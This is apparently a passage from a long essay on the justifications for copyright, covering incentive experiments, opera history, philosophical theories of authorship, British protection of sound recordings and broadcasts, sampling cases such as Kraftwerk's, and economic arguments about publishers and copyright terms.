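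| Say what simple drawings might be | No significant difference in creative output |
| Find the two numbers that add up to a target (a task with no creativity in it) | No significant difference |

Earlier research gave some reason to expect the opposite, since psychologists have found that people who expect a reward sometimes produce less creative work and that very large rewards can make them perform worse under pressure. The high thresholds had neither effect in these experiments. Setting the threshold at the top 5% rather than the top half also made no significant difference.

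Sprigman, one of the researchers, later wrote in *Copyright and Creative Incentives* (2017) that the copyright group did no better than the group with no incentive. This is true of the scores, but in the wagon task 45.1% of the no-incentive group overloaded their wagons, compared with 19.4% of the copyright group and 11.3% of the patent groups. An overweight wagon earned no points, and the researchers left these wagons out when they compared the value of the loads, so that comparison understates how much the incentives helped.

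The experiments give some support to a high threshold but little evidence about the low one that courts use. Nearly every work passes the test in *Feist*, and no author has to outperform half of her competitors to get a copyright. The patent groups also had more to gain from each extra point once they were past the threshold, which may have motivated them as much as the threshold did. The participants were not professional artists, had only minutes to work, and knew the exact rules, whereas few authors know the legal standard of originality.

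### Operas, pop songs and jokes

The incentive argument assumes that creators respond to copyright, and the best evidence that they do comes from Italy. Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright laws in 1801 because of French rule, while six other Italian states began to follow only about 25 years later. In *Copyrights and Creativity*, Giorcelli and Moser (2020) compared opera production in states with and without copyright. The difference came from the timing of Napoleon's victories, so the states with the liveliest opera houses probably did not just choose to adopt copyright first.

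They found that copyright led to more and better operas. Sprigman gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 2,598 operas that premiered between 1770 and 1900. Output in Lombardy and Venetia rose by about 150% after 1801, compared with about 54% in the states without copyright. The number of operas popular in their day rose 4.6-fold, and the number with full recordings still on sale in 2014 rose tenfold.

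Composers also moved to the states with copyright. Between 1801 and 1821, 43 composers born outside Lombardy premiered an opera there, and 13 born outside Venetia premiered one there, compared with five outsiders in all the other states combined. This shows that composers cared about copyright. But some of the new operas in Milan might otherwise have opened in Rome or Naples, so the increase for Italy as a whole was probably smaller than the comparison between states suggests.

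The original copyright lasted for the composer's life plus ten years, and a later extension to life plus 40 had no clear effect on the number or quality of operas. One would expect this, because people value distant income less. At an interest rate of 5%, a pound received in 100 years is worth less than a penny today, so the last decades of a modern copyright add very little incentive to write a book. In a later summary, *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, Giorcelli and Moser call for more systematic research on these trade-offs.

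Sprigman reviews the other evidence and finds a weaker link between copyright and creative output than the theory predicts. After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, the main American record labels' revenues fell by more than 60% in real terms. Yet the economist Joel Waldfogel, who used critics' lists of the best music to track output, found no decline in the quantity or quality of new music. Musicians had turned to live concerts, and the internet had made recording and distribution cheaper, not just copying. The number of new Indian films did fall between 1985 and 2000, when video recorders and cable television made piracy easy, but it recovered as new multiplex cinemas drew paying audiences back.

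Some fields do well with little help from copyright. Comedians seldom sue over stolen jokes, but they shame and boycott the thieves. Fashion designs are copied constantly. The copies help turn a design into a trend, which sends the most fashionable customers looking for something new. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia, which outlasted Microsoft's copyrighted encyclopedia, Encarta.

Most of these cases fit the incentive model quite well. Landes and Posner expected authors to need copyright less when copies are poor substitutes or when publishing brings other rewards. A recording, for example, is a poor substitute for a live concert. Writing and staging an opera also costs far more than writing a joke. The evidence supports a fairly short copyright for works that are expensive to create and easy to copy. It gives very little support to a term of 70 years after the author's death, or to the same term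 for every kind of authorial work.

### Labour and personality

Many people think that a novelist deserves the rights in her book even if she would have written it without them. The philosopher John Locke gave one argument for this in the late seventeenth century, though he was thinking mainly of land and its produce. He argued that people own their labour, so someone who mixes labour with an unowned thing gains a right to the result, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". A novel meets this condition more easily than a field does, because fencing a field keeps other people out, while anybody can still write a different novel on the same subject.

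Locke's argument resembles the reasoning in *Walter v Lane* and has the same difficulty with creativity. The restaurant compiler, who laboured for a year, appears to have a better claim than the critic, who laboured for an afternoon. Locke's argument also gives no obvious reason why the right should end. As Valkonen and White explain, the House of Lords decided in *Donaldson v Beckett* (1774) that copyright exists only because a statute grants it, which leaves Parliament free to set its limits.

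Other philosophers based the right on the author's personality. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that a book is a speech its author makes to the public through a publisher, so anyone who prints it without permission makes the author speak without consent. He did not extend this argument to pictures, which he thought anyone who owned a copy could reproduce freely. G. W. F. Hegel argued in 1820 that people give their will an existence outside themselves through property. Talent and knowledge are internal, but a book puts them into a form that other people can own and use. The buyer of a copy gets full use of it, but the author keeps the power to make more.

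A direct reason for requiring creativity is that creative choices reflect the author's personality. Anybody who walked the same streets would have produced the same list of 500 restaurants, so we learn nothing about the compiler from it, whereas the critic's list of 20 depends on her taste. The Court of Justice uses similar language about the author's personality.

The personality argument also underlies moral rights, where it can conflict with the incentive argument. Some countries let authors reclaim a copyright after a number of years, or give artists a share of the price when a painting is resold. Landes and Posner argue that such rules reduce the incentive to create. A publisher or dealer who must share future gains will pay less upfront, so the author gives up guaranteed income for a chance of more later, which leaves an author who dislikes risk worse off. Someone who thinks a work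 remains part of its author may still want such rules.

An incentive can work on anyone who will spend money in the hope of a return, including a company, but the philosophers' arguments require a person. Locke starts from each person's ownership of himself, although he did not insist that owners do the work with their own hands. He counted "the grass my horse has bit" and the turf his servant had cut as his own property. Kant's and Hegel's arguments require somebody who is speaking, or whose will the work expresses, and an employer cannot meet that requirement by paying wages. For example, a firm that hires ten people to copy names off doorbells has no personality to express, even though it has money at stake.

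## How recordings, films and broadcasts are protected without originality

A record company has no personality to express, so its claim to copyright must rest on something other than authorship. Parliament avoided this problem when it first gave record makers a copyright, in 1911, by treating them as if they were authors.

### The owner of the plate

At the start of the twentieth century, British composers earned nothing from records of their music. A court had held in *Boosey v Whight* that a perforated music roll did not infringe the copyright in the sheet music, and record companies relied on that decision. Under the 1911 copyright bill, composers would control recordings of their work. The record industry asked for a compulsory licence to record any piece that another company had already recorded, in return for a royalty.

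*A new era and new legislation*, a chapter in a history of British and Australian copyright, quotes an exchange of letters in The Times in which John Drummond Robertson of the Gramophone Company argued the record industry's case. Robertson accepted that the composer's contribution to a record was indispensable, "but so also is the work of the artist and the manufacturer". George Bernard Shaw called the letter unanswerable because "its audacity paralyses all the nervous centres". A music publisher pointed out that Robertson's company had made more than £358,000 in three years.

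Parliament gave composers a right over recordings and gave the industry a compulsory licence. It also gave record companies a copyright in the records themselves, which caused much less argument. The bill's clause, as printed in The Talking Machine World (1911), provided for copyright in records "in like manner as if such contrivances were musical works". The owner of the original plate, from which the factory pressed its discs, would "be deemed to be the author", so a company could be treated as the author of a musical work simply by owning the plate. The House of Lords had similarly treated the reporter as an author in *Walter v Lane*.

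### A quarrel about televised sport

In 1950 the Football Association, the Greyhound Racing Association and 92 other sports bodies were campaigning for a copyright in sporting events. The BBC, then the only broadcaster, would pay no more than £250 to televise an event, while clubs and pubs charged admission to watch the broadcast. The promoters also feared that spectators would stay at home. In April 1951 Harold Wilson, the minister responsible for trade, set up a committee to review the whole of copyright law. Sir Henry Gregory soon took over as chairman, and the committee reported in 1952.

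The BBC also wanted copyright in its broadcasts, and the Gregory Committee agreed. *Reform*, another chapter of the same history, quotes the committee's reasons. "Labour, skill and money" went into a broadcast or a gramophone record, and the committee saw no justification for leaving either open to piracy. The BBC put its programmes together at considerable cost and paid for any copyright material in them, so the committee thought it "nothing more than natural justice" that the BBC should control the copying of what it made.

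A boxing promoter could have made the same argument about a title fight, but the committee refused to give promoters any protection. It observed that copyright had never extended to a horse race, and warned that a "thick hedge of licences" would grow up if broadcasters needed permission from everyone involved in an event. *Reform* fairly criticises the committee's reasons as inconsistent, because sports bodies also invest in their stadiums and competitions. Fixation (the capture of sounds or images in a lasting form) can't explain why broadcasts are protected and events are not, since a live broadcast is no more fixed than the match it shows.

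A better reason is that a promoter can usually keep cameras out of the ground, but a broadcaster cannot stop people with recording equipment from receiving its signal. Mirabel Topham, whose company leased Aintree racecourse, kept television cameras away from the 1956 Grand National. *A new British Act and the Spicer Committee* explains that she was protesting against promoters' lack of a copyright, but she was able to ban the cameras without one.

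The committee wanted investors to have visibly weaker rights than authors. It called investors' rights "subsidiary" and suggested that Parliament find a name for them other than copyright. It also proposed a term of 25 years for records and films, because it thought 50 excessive compared with the protection given to other commercial products. Parliament granted the rights but called them copyright, and made most of them last 50 years.

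### Two Parts, then one list

The *Copyright Act 1956* kept the two kinds of protection apart. Part I covered original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. Part II covered sound recordings, films, broadcasts and published editions, and had no originality test. A sound recording qualified if its maker had the right nationality or residence, or if it was first published in the right country. Section 16 made each Part II copyright "additional to, and independent of" any copyright under Part I, so a record company's copyright did not reduce the composer's.

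Some of the new rights were tailored to particular businesses. Only the BBC and the Independent Television Authority could own copyright in a broadcast. Showing a television programme in public infringed only if the audience had paid, which covered pubs that charged for admission. A publisher could stop people from photographing its page layout, but not from setting the same text in new type.

Continental lawyers concluded that a company could not hold a right that belonged to human creators, so they gave investors a different right. Austria created "related rights" for performers, record and film producers, and broadcasters in 1936, and Italy did so in 1941. At a 1948 meeting in Brussels, the members of the Berne Convention, the main treaty on authors' rights, declined to cover record companies and broadcasters under the treaty but agreed to study their claims.

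The result was a separate treaty, the Rome Convention of 1961. It protected performers against the unauthorised recording or broadcasting of their performances. Record producers could authorise or forbid the copying of their records, and broadcasters could do the same for the recording and rebroadcasting of their programmes. The treaty gave film producers no rights. It set a minimum term of 20 years, closer to the Gregory Committee's figure than to Parliament's.

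Britain's 1988 Act reversed this by abolishing the two Parts and listing all eight kinds of subject matter together as "works". It also calls the first owner of each an "author", and provides that the author of a sound recording is its producer. This simplifies drafting, because one set of rules on infringement and licensing can cover everything. But it hides the distinction that the Gregory Committee had wanted to make obvious, and a record company is again an author in law, as it was in 1911.

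| Act | The record company's legal title | First owner of a sound recording | Length of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Author of something treated as a musical work | Owner of the original plate | 50 years from the making of the plate |
| 1956 | Maker | Owner of the physical record at the time of recording, or a customer who commissioned and paid for the recording | 50 years from first publication, and no end date before publication |
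| 1988, as amended | Producer, and therefore author | Person who made the necessary arrangements | 50 years from making, or 70 from release if that comes within the 50 |

### A new recording and its owner

British law now requires little more than a new fixation to protect a sound recording or film. If a householder's doorbell camera records a fox crossing the drive, the footage is legally a film and the householder has copyright in it. Copyright does not cover any part of a recording that is copied from an earlier one, so an archive that adds a new string accompaniment to a piano recording from 1930 gets a right in the strings but none in the piano. A broadcast needs no fixation, because the right covers the transmission. Under the Act, copyright in a repeat expires with the copyright in the first broadcast, to stop broadcasters from renewing their rights indefinitely.

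Copyright in a sound recording used to depend mainly on who owned the tape, but now depends on who organised the recording. If a studio invited a singer in to try out its microphones in 1960 and recorded her on its own tape, the studio owned the copyright, but if she had commissioned and paid for the session, she owned it. Films already had a different test in 1956, under which the maker was whoever undertook the "arrangements necessary" for the film, and the 1988 Act extended this test to sound recordings. This test fits the purpose of the right better, because the cost of a recording goes mostly on musicians and studio time.

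Treaties and courts describe the producer slightly differently. The Geneva Convention of 1971, a treaty against record piracy, defines the producer as the person or company that "first fixes" the sounds. The CJEU's *Sampling without authorisation can infringe a phonogram producer's rights* (2019) describes producers as those who finance recordings. Both descriptions usually fit the same person, but they may fit different people if a band records itself at home with money lent by a friend. Neither requires the producer to contribute anything artistic.

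### Playing it yourself

Under the 1956 Act, the owner of a recording could control making a record "embodying the recording", playing it in public and broadcasting it. The 1988 Act added other rights, but the principle is the same. A soundalike does not embody the original recording, so it does not infringe the copyright in it, however close the imitation.

If a record company asks an advertiser for £50,000 to use a famous track, the advertiser can instead hire session musicians for £5,000 to reproduce every note and studio effect. Like a band recording a cover version, it pays the songwriters but not the record company. This partly follows from the purpose of the right to a recording, because the advertiser has paid for its own recording session. But it has not paid for the weeks the original producer spent finding the right drum sound, or for the marketing that made the track famous. The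 right protects those investments only against people who copy the recording itself.

It is harder to say how much of a recording someone must take before the owner can object. As in the case about cricket clips, there is no originality to measure, so judges have looked at why the recording is protected and have reached rather different results.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

In 1977 the German electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall". Twenty years later Moses Pelham and Martin Haas copied about two seconds of its rhythm and looped them through "Nur mir", a song for the hip-hop artist Sabrina Setlur. Two members of Kraftwerk, Ralf Hütter and Florian Schneider-Esleben, sued. They relied mainly on their right as producers of the recording, which did not require them to prove that two seconds of rhythm were an original composition. *The use of short extracts from sound recordings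 in sampling* (Griffiths, 2019) equates this right with British copyright in sound recordings. Hütter and Schneider-Esleben pointed out that Pelham could have played the rhythm himself.

Kraftwerk won in the ordinary German courts, but the Constitutional Court overturned the result because the judges had given too little weight to artistic freedom. The case then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), where Advocate General Maciej Szpunar took the strictest view in a non-binding opinion. According to the CJEU's summary, he reasoned that the law protects a recording because it is a fixation of sounds, not because of how they are arranged, so it is an indivisible whole and nobody may copy any of it. A producer owns the recording of a single word or note, even though nobody can own the word or note itself by putting it in a song.

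In *Pelham and Others* (2019), the CJEU held that even a very short sample of a recording is in principle a reproduction "in part", which the producer can forbid. It made an exception for a sample changed so much that it is "unrecognisable to the ear", because forbidding this would not strike a fair balance between the producer's rights and the freedom of the arts. *The CJEU Pelham decision* (2019) quotes the court's economic reason for the exception, that such sampling does not interfere with the producer's chance of "satisfactory returns" on the investment.

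Producers also have a right to control the distribution of copies, which the Court interpreted more narrowly. It held that a record that merely contains a sample of another record is not a copy of that record. Wolters Kluwer's *Sample, sample in my song, can they tell where you are from?* explains that the distribution right exists to fight piracy and let producers recoup their money, so it covers only records that could substitute for the original.

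I find the two answers hard to reconcile. Nobody buys "Nur mir" instead of "Metall auf Metall", whether or not they recognise the loop. Kraftwerk loses only a fee for the sample, and Pelham would owe that fee only if the law required him to ask permission. Szpunar noted that producers can earn money by licensing samples, but by the same reasoning a producer should control every use that somebody might pay for. The ruling also gives a producer control over smaller fragments than a composer can claim, since a composer must show that the fragment is original.

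The dispute has since returned to the CJEU. EU law lets member states allow the use of protected material for pastiche, and Germany introduced such an exception in June 2021. In April 2026 the CJEU held that the exception can cover sampling (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'*, 2026). The new piece must be noticeably different from the old one and engage with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue, such as a tribute or a critical comment. The German court still has to apply this test to "Nur mir", but it had already noted that the song engages artistically with Kraftwerk's rhythm.

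A musician in the EU can therefore use a sample that nobody can recognise, and may be able to use a recognisable one if listeners hear it as a comment on the original. A recognisable sample used only because it sounds good risks infringing. British courts still take account of the 2019 ruling, but the 2026 ruling does not bind them. The 1988 Act also requires that the defendant took a "substantial part" of the recording, and it is unclear whether two seconds would be enough.

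### A cutting from the newspaper

In the leading British case on page layout, the deciding question was whether a substantial part had been copied. Marks and Spencer subscribed to a press cuttings service and made further copies of the newspaper articles for its staff. The service had a licence from the Newspaper Licensing Agency, but according to the Law Gazette the retailer had none for the extra copies. The agency sued for infringement of its copyright in the typographical arrangement, which newspapers had assigned to it. The claim concerned only how the articles looked on the page, not their separate authorial copyright as literary works.

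The result depended on what the right protected. As Swan Turton's *Press cuttings and copyright* recounts, the agency won in the High Court. The judge treated the layout of each article as a separate work, so anyone who photocopied an article copied a whole work. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal in 2001 in *Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd v Marks and Spencer Plc*. The Lords held that the right protected the arrangement of the whole newspaper, meaning the combination of many elements that gave the paper its look. A cutting did not reproduce enough of that combination to be a substantial part. Lord Hoffmann doubted that anything less than a full page could do so.

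This makes sense because the publisher paid a designer to decide how the headlines, columns, pictures and advertisements fit together, and a single article in a standard typeface shows little of that work. Marks and Spencer's staff were interested in what the articles said. The publisher had paid for the writing too, but authorial copyright protected that.

The Lords and the Court of Justice both started from the purpose of the right, yet the Lords let a company copy entire articles while the Court of Justice let a band object to the use of two seconds of drumming. The main difference is that the Lords looked for the investment in the newspaper as a whole and asked how much of it a cutting captured, whereas the Court of Justice assumed that every recognisable fragment of a recording contained some of it. Under the Court of Justice's approach, copying the layout of one newspaper article would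 probably have infringed. The idea of protecting investment explains why anyone may record a soundalike, but a judge cannot use it to decide when a copied piece is too small to infringe.

### Records as works of authorship

American law has no separate category for investors. Before Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1909, even the record industry was unsure whether records could be copyrighted. The Constitution lets Congress protect authors' "writings", and in 1908 the Supreme Court had held that piano rolls were not copies of the music. ARSC, an association of sound archivists and collectors, reports that a lawyer for the Victor record company told the committee drafting the Act that if the rolls were not copies, they were not writings either. His boss asked the committee to add records to the list of copyrightable works. Congress left them out, and federal copyright did not cover new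 recordings until February 1972.

US law now protects a sound recording as a "work of authorship", so it must meet the same standard of originality as a book. Recordings usually meet it easily, because a singer interprets the song and an engineer chooses the microphones and mixes the sound. The congressional report on the 1976 Copyright Act mentions recordings of birdcalls, in which only the record producer's contribution can have copyright. A recordist who positions her microphones carefully and edits out the traffic will probably qualify. If she leaves a recorder running in a hedge overnight and publishes the result unedited, she has a copyright in Britain but quite possibly not in the United States. This difference also matters for recordings made by AI.

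The American right is much like the British one in scope. It covers only the actual sounds in the recording, and the statute expressly lets other people make their own recordings that imitate them. Congress thus required originality, as it does for authors' works, but gave only the narrow protection typical of an investor's right.

American courts disagree about whether very short samples need a licence. In *Bridgeport Music v Dimension Films* (2005), a rap group had lowered the pitch of a two-second guitar chord and looped it. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that any sample, however small, needs a licence, partly because a sampler saves the cost of hiring a musician. In *VMG Salsoul v Ciccone* (2016), an appeals court in California refused to follow *Bridgeport*. Madonna's "Vogue" had used a burst of horns lasting less than a quarter of a second, which the court thought an average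 listener would not recognise as borrowed. The court rejected the argument about saved costs, citing *Feist*, the telephone directory case.

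## The case for rewarding investment in production and distribution

Investors asked Parliament for exclusive rights two centuries before gramophone records existed. In December 1709 a group of influential stationers, as London's booksellers and printers were known, complained to the House of Commons that rivals were reprinting their books, "even to their utter Ruin, and the Discouragement of all Writers". Parliament passed the Statute of Anne four months later.

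### Authors or purchasers

Ronan Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710*, describes how the bill changed in Parliament. The first draft treated a book as ordinary property and set no time limit. The final Act gave 21 years to books already in print and 14 years to new ones, and let anyone own these rights, not just members of the Stationers' Company. If a new book's author was still alive after 14 years, the right returned to him for another 14. Deazley thinks the House of Lords meant the second term to benefit authors alone, because a single longer term would have left the right with its owner, probably a bookseller.

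The Act named authors first but let them sell their rights. Under the text in The History of Copyright's *The Statute of Anne, 1710*, the right in an existing book went to any bookseller or printer who had bought it, and the right in a new book went to the author "and his Assignee, or Assigns". Jessica Litman (2018) argues in *What We Don't See When We See Copyright as Property* that this worked out well for the stationers. She says authors sold them their copyrights because the stationers had the printing presses, and that publishers have held most copyrights ever since.

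In Deazley's view, Parliament mainly wanted useful books to keep appearing, and it needed both authors and booksellers for that. A bookseller won't pay for a manuscript that a rival can reprint, so to that extent his right is only a means of paying the author. If the author would have written the book for nothing, the bookseller's right needs a justification of its own.

Landes and Posner set this problem aside by treating author and publisher as one person, and acknowledged that this skipped several interesting questions. In the example of the £24,000 novel, the author's time might account for £14,000 of the cost, and the publisher's spending on editing and typesetting for the other £10,000. A novelist who writes for pleasure may not need the £14,000. The publisher still needs to recover its £10,000, but it earns only £8,000 if rivals reprint the novel after 1,000 copies.

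### Copyright without creators

In *Copyright without Creators*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2014) argues that copyright is justified because it supports the firms that choose, distribute and market what artists make. He calls these firms intermediaries, a term that covers publishers, record labels and film studios. He accepts a common objection to the usual theory of copyright, that some artists would create without payment and need little capital to do it. Intermediaries, however, work for profit and bear high costs and risks.

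Part of the cost comes from the difficulty of judging a novel before reading it. Readers rely on reviews, famous names and the publisher's judgment, and publishers spend money sorting through manuscripts and bringing the chosen ones to readers' attention. A publisher can't solve this problem by offering refunds to disappointed readers, since every reader could claim to be disappointed.

The investment is risky because few titles succeed. According to Barnett, American publishers issued about 25,000 new hardback titles for general readers in 1986. Fewer than 200 of them (less than 1%) became bestsellers, but those brought in nearly $1 billion of the $1.7 billion that readers spent, or almost 60%.

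### Ten free manuscripts

Suppose ten authors each give a publisher a manuscript and ask for no money. The publisher spends £15,000 on editing, producing and marketing each one. Nine of the books each earn £4,000 more than the cost of making the copies. The tenth is a hit, and copiers reprint only that one.

| | Exclusive rights | Rivals copy the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on ten titles | £150,000 | £150,000 |
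| Margin on nine titles | £36,000 | £36,000 |
| Margin on the hit | £160,000 | £40,000 |
| Total margin | £196,000 | £76,000 |
| Profit or loss | £46,000 profit | £74,000 loss |

With exclusive rights, the hit makes £145,000 in profit, which covers the £99,000 the publisher loses on the other nine. A copier has no such losses. If the publisher expects copying, it turns down all ten manuscripts, even though every author was willing to work for nothing.

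The publisher doesn't know which book will be the hit. If it did, it would publish only that one, and even the reduced margin of £40,000 would easily cover the £15,000. In this example, the exclusive right mostly pays for finding out what readers want.

The example also shows that protection need not be complete. The publisher breaks even when the hit earns £114,000, so copying that took away a quarter of the hit's margin would leave the list slightly profitable. A head start over the copiers or a loyal readership might keep the loss that small.

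Authors could publish their own books, but they would be less able than publishers to bear the risk. Suppose each title has an independent one-in-ten chance of being a hit. An author who pays to publish one book has a 90% chance of losing £11,000. A publisher with ten titles has a 35% chance of getting no hits and losing money, and one with a hundred titles has about a 21% chance of losing money. Barnett accepts that an artist can spread some risk over several projects, but not nearly as well as a large company can.

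### Dissemination in the Supreme Court

In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the US Supreme Court accepted that copyright may aim to get works to the public as well as to promote their creation. Many foreign works still under copyright at home had been in the American public domain, for instance because their owners had not met American formalities. In 1994 Congress gave these works the rest of the copyright term they would otherwise have had, to comply with the Berne Convention. Conductors, musicians and publishers who had been using the works for free challenged the law in court.

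The Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to "promote the Progress of Science", where "Science" has its old meaning of knowledge in general. In *Lawrence Golan v. Eric H. Holder, Jr., Attorney General* (2012), the challengers argued that a right in a work that already exists cannot encourage anyone to create it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied for the majority that nothing in the text confines progress to "incentives for creation". She pointed out that federal copyright had depended on publication until 1976, so it had mainly encouraged people to publish. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Court had already allowed Congress to add 20 years to existing copyrights.

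The Supreme Court decided *Golan v. Holder* by six votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog. Stephen Breyer, who had made the "uneasy case" against copyright as a young professor, dissented. ARL (2012), an association of research libraries, quotes his view that copyright gives authors private benefits for a public reason, "to elicit new creation". He argued that once a work exists, copyright tends to restrict its dissemination because the lack of competition raises the price.

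*Golan* settles what Congress may do, but it offers little economic support for rewarding publishers. A conductor who had performed a foreign symphony for free now had to pay, which probably meant fewer performances. The majority relied on a more distant benefit, that full membership of Berne would protect American works abroad and so encourage investment in them. Barnett's argument is more direct, because in his theory a book reaches readers only if someone takes the risk of publishing it.

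### Buying the author's rights

The publisher of the ten manuscripts does not need an entrepreneurial copyright. Each author owns the copyright in the text, even if they wrote it without pay, and can transfer it to the publisher. The publisher can then sue anyone who reprints the hit. Barnett wrote about American law, and his argument mostly supports letting authors sell their rights. It does not show that investors need a separate right of their own.

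Producers need a right of their own when there is no author's right to buy. A record company that pays an orchestra to play Beethoven has no composer's copyright to buy that would stop a rival from copying the recording. The same is true of a recordist who waits for a blackbird to sing.

A company that records a song still under copyright gets no exclusive rights in the tune, because the composer wants as many singers as possible to record it. If a rival copies the company's recording and pays the composer the usual royalty, the composer has no complaint, but the company loses the money it spent on the session. Only a right in the recording protects that spending, and the right can be as narrow as the British one, because other companies can pay for their own sessions.

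Having a single owner is also convenient. A film or an orchestral recording involves dozens of people, and if a company had to collect rights from all of them, one contributor could hold out for more money. American law deals with this partly by treating many commissioned contributions to films as works made for hire, which the company owns from the start. But this convenience is a reason to give existing rights to one owner, rather than to create an additional right, which can make things harder for later users by requiring one more licence.

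### Wheelbarrows and hot sauce

Most businesses spend money finding and promoting products without getting an exclusive right in return. If a supermarket spends £100,000 persuading people to eat an unfamiliar fruit, every other supermarket can sell it the next day. Litman accepts that publishers' work can take a lot of creativity, but adds that selling wheelbarrows or hot sauce can too. Barnett reports similar objections from the law professors Mark Lemley and Wendy Gordon and from Breyer's dissent in *Golan*.

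Barnett's first reply is that copiers would take only the hits, as in the ten-manuscript example. Rival supermarkets will also stock only the kinds of fruit that catch on. But they still have to buy the fruit from a grower at much the same price, whereas someone who copies a recording avoids paying for the musicians and the studio. The argument is therefore much stronger for production costs than for marketing costs.

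Barnett also argues that exclusive rights let firms buy, sell and borrow against works, so that each work ends up with the firm best able to exploit it. Without these rights, a firm has to earn its money from something else it can restrict access to, so a record label might have to rely on concerts even if it is better at making records. An owner who would rather give the music away can still do so under copyright, so the stronger right leaves more business models open. This is a reasonable point about owners, but it leaves out people who want to use the work and can't afford a licence. He calls his evidence from the music market "merely suggestive".

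### Who gets the money

Litman thinks publishers and record labels once had a good reason to keep most of the revenue, because reaching a large audience took paper, presses, warehouses and trucks, or broadcast towers and satellites. Digital copies and streams can be very cheap, but authors report earning less than before. One survey she cites found in 2018 that authors' average earnings had fallen by 15% since 2013.

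She gives several examples of where the money goes instead. Record contracts traditionally paid artists a small share of disc sales, because discs were expensive to make and ship, and a larger share when the label licensed the music to another business. When labels licensed songs to download services, they insisted on paying artists the smaller share, although they had no discs to make. Some labels took part of their payment from the streaming service Spotify as shares in the company, which they did not have to pass on to artists. Sony sold half of its shares in 2018 for an estimated $761 million, and later promised artists a portion.

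More rights don't necessarily help authors who have little bargaining power. In 2001 a group of freelance journalists won a Supreme Court case against the New York Times, which had licensed their articles to electronic databases without asking. The newspaper then told about 27,000 freelancers that it would remove their articles unless they gave up their claims without payment. The Times and other large publishers also began to demand all rights in future articles for no extra money.

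This is more awkward for anyone who defends copyright as a way of paying authors than for Barnett, who expects most of the money to go to the firms that bear most of the costs. But if those costs have fallen and the firms' share has not, copyright now pays them more than they need. In *Copyright Without Creators*, the working-paper version of the article, Barnett (2013) replies that production and distribution have become cheaper in some media, but that screening and marketing have not and may cost more. In the later version he cites estimates of up to $100,000 to market an ordinary album and over $500,000 for one by a major artist. A campaign to get a song onto commercial radio could cost about $500,000 by itself. Cheap distribution also means more competition for listeners, and a study of British downloads in 2008 found that 85% of the available music did not sell.

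These figures show what labels chose to spend when they could keep the profits from a hit, not how much spending it takes for good music to reach listeners. Some radio campaign spending only moves airtime from one song to another, so if every label halved its budget, the public might hear much the same music. The figures are also old, and even at the time, as Barnett acknowledges, the economist Joel Waldfogel was arguing that internet radio and social media let artists find an audience more cheaply.

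Guy Pessach (2013), in *Deconstructing Disintermediation*, doubts that authors would gain much if weaker copyright drove the old firms out. He expected Google, YouTube and Facebook to replace them. These companies earn money from advertising, and in his view they direct most people's attention to a narrow range of popular material and invest less in making new work. A musician who escapes a record label may end up negotiating with an even stronger company.

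More recently, Barnett (2025), in *The Free Content Illusion*, notes that revenues recovered through streaming after the losses from file sharing. He contrasts this with the news industry, which struggled because it had not found similar ways to control access. The comparison suggests that investors need a way to keep out people who don't pay. It is hard to say how much copyright contributed, though, since Barnett attributes much of the recovery to contracts and technology.

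### Audiobooks of old novels

People who want longer copyrights often argue that a work with no owner will be neglected, because nobody will pay for a new audiobook of an old novel if rivals can record the same novel. They also argue that the public may lose its taste for the book if there are too many versions, or bad ones. Christopher Buccafusco and Paul Heald (2012) tested all three claims in *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain?*

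Buccafusco and Heald compared American bestsellers from 1913 to 1922, which were in the public domain, with those from 1923 to 1932, which were still under copyright. They also picked 20 novels from each group that people still read widely. *Buccafusco and Heald (2012)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's catalogue of empirical studies, records that they searched the main online audiobook shops and checked the results against a trade listing. The figures come from Written Description (2012), an intellectual property blog.

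| | Public domain | Under copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Bestsellers in the sample | 171 | 174 |
| Available as an audiobook | 33% | 16% |
| Available, among the 20 still widely read | 100% | 80% |
| Recordings per recorded title, among those 20 | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| Price per minute on CD, among those 20 | $0.038 | $0.050 |
| Listeners' rating of professional readings, out of 6 | 4.30 | 4.17 |

The public-domain novels were twice as likely as the copyrighted ones to have an audiobook, and CDs of the popular public-domain titles were 24% cheaper. Volunteers had made the only recordings of about 10% of the public-domain novels, so the gap in professional recordings was smaller than the table suggests. Listeners rated amateur readings lower than professional ones, at about 3.5. Listeners who gave lower ratings also tended to think a copy of the book should sell for less, but Buccafusco and Heald found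 no sign that this depended on whether the novel was under copyright.

The companies that recorded these novels invested in production and distribution without any exclusive right in the text, which is good evidence against extending authors' copyright to encourage new editions. But each company still had a copyright in its own recording, so the study is not evidence against an investor's right. If anything, it suggests that this narrow right is enough for a company to pay for a reader and a studio, even if a competitor can record the same book.

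The study doesn't show whether Barnett is right about new works. These novels had all been bestsellers, so the audiobook companies knew from past sales which titles readers had liked. The publisher of ten unknown manuscripts has no such sales record. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *What happens when books enter the public domain* (2019), Heald's other studies also found public-domain works more available, but until then they had all covered only the United States. They therefore had to compare different books, such as those from before and after 1923.

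### Fifty years or seventy

The same arguments came up when European record companies asked for a longer copyright term. A recording's copyright then ran for 50 years from its release, and the early hits of British rock and roll were about to lose protection. Cliff Richard, whose first hit came out in 1958, was among the performers who campaigned for an extension. In 2006 Andrew Gowers's review for the British Treasury recommended keeping the term at 50 years. The European Commission proposed 95 years in 2008, the EU settled on 70 in 2011, and Britain adopted the 70-year term in 2013.

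Extending protection from 50 to 70 years adds very little to the incentive to produce new recordings. At an interest rate of 5%, the extension would make a recording that earned the same amount every year worth about 6% more to its producer. Most recordings earn less as they age. If earnings fell by 5% a year, the extension would add only about 0.6%. On a list of titles worth £196,000, that is less than £1,200, which would not pay for a tenth of another title.

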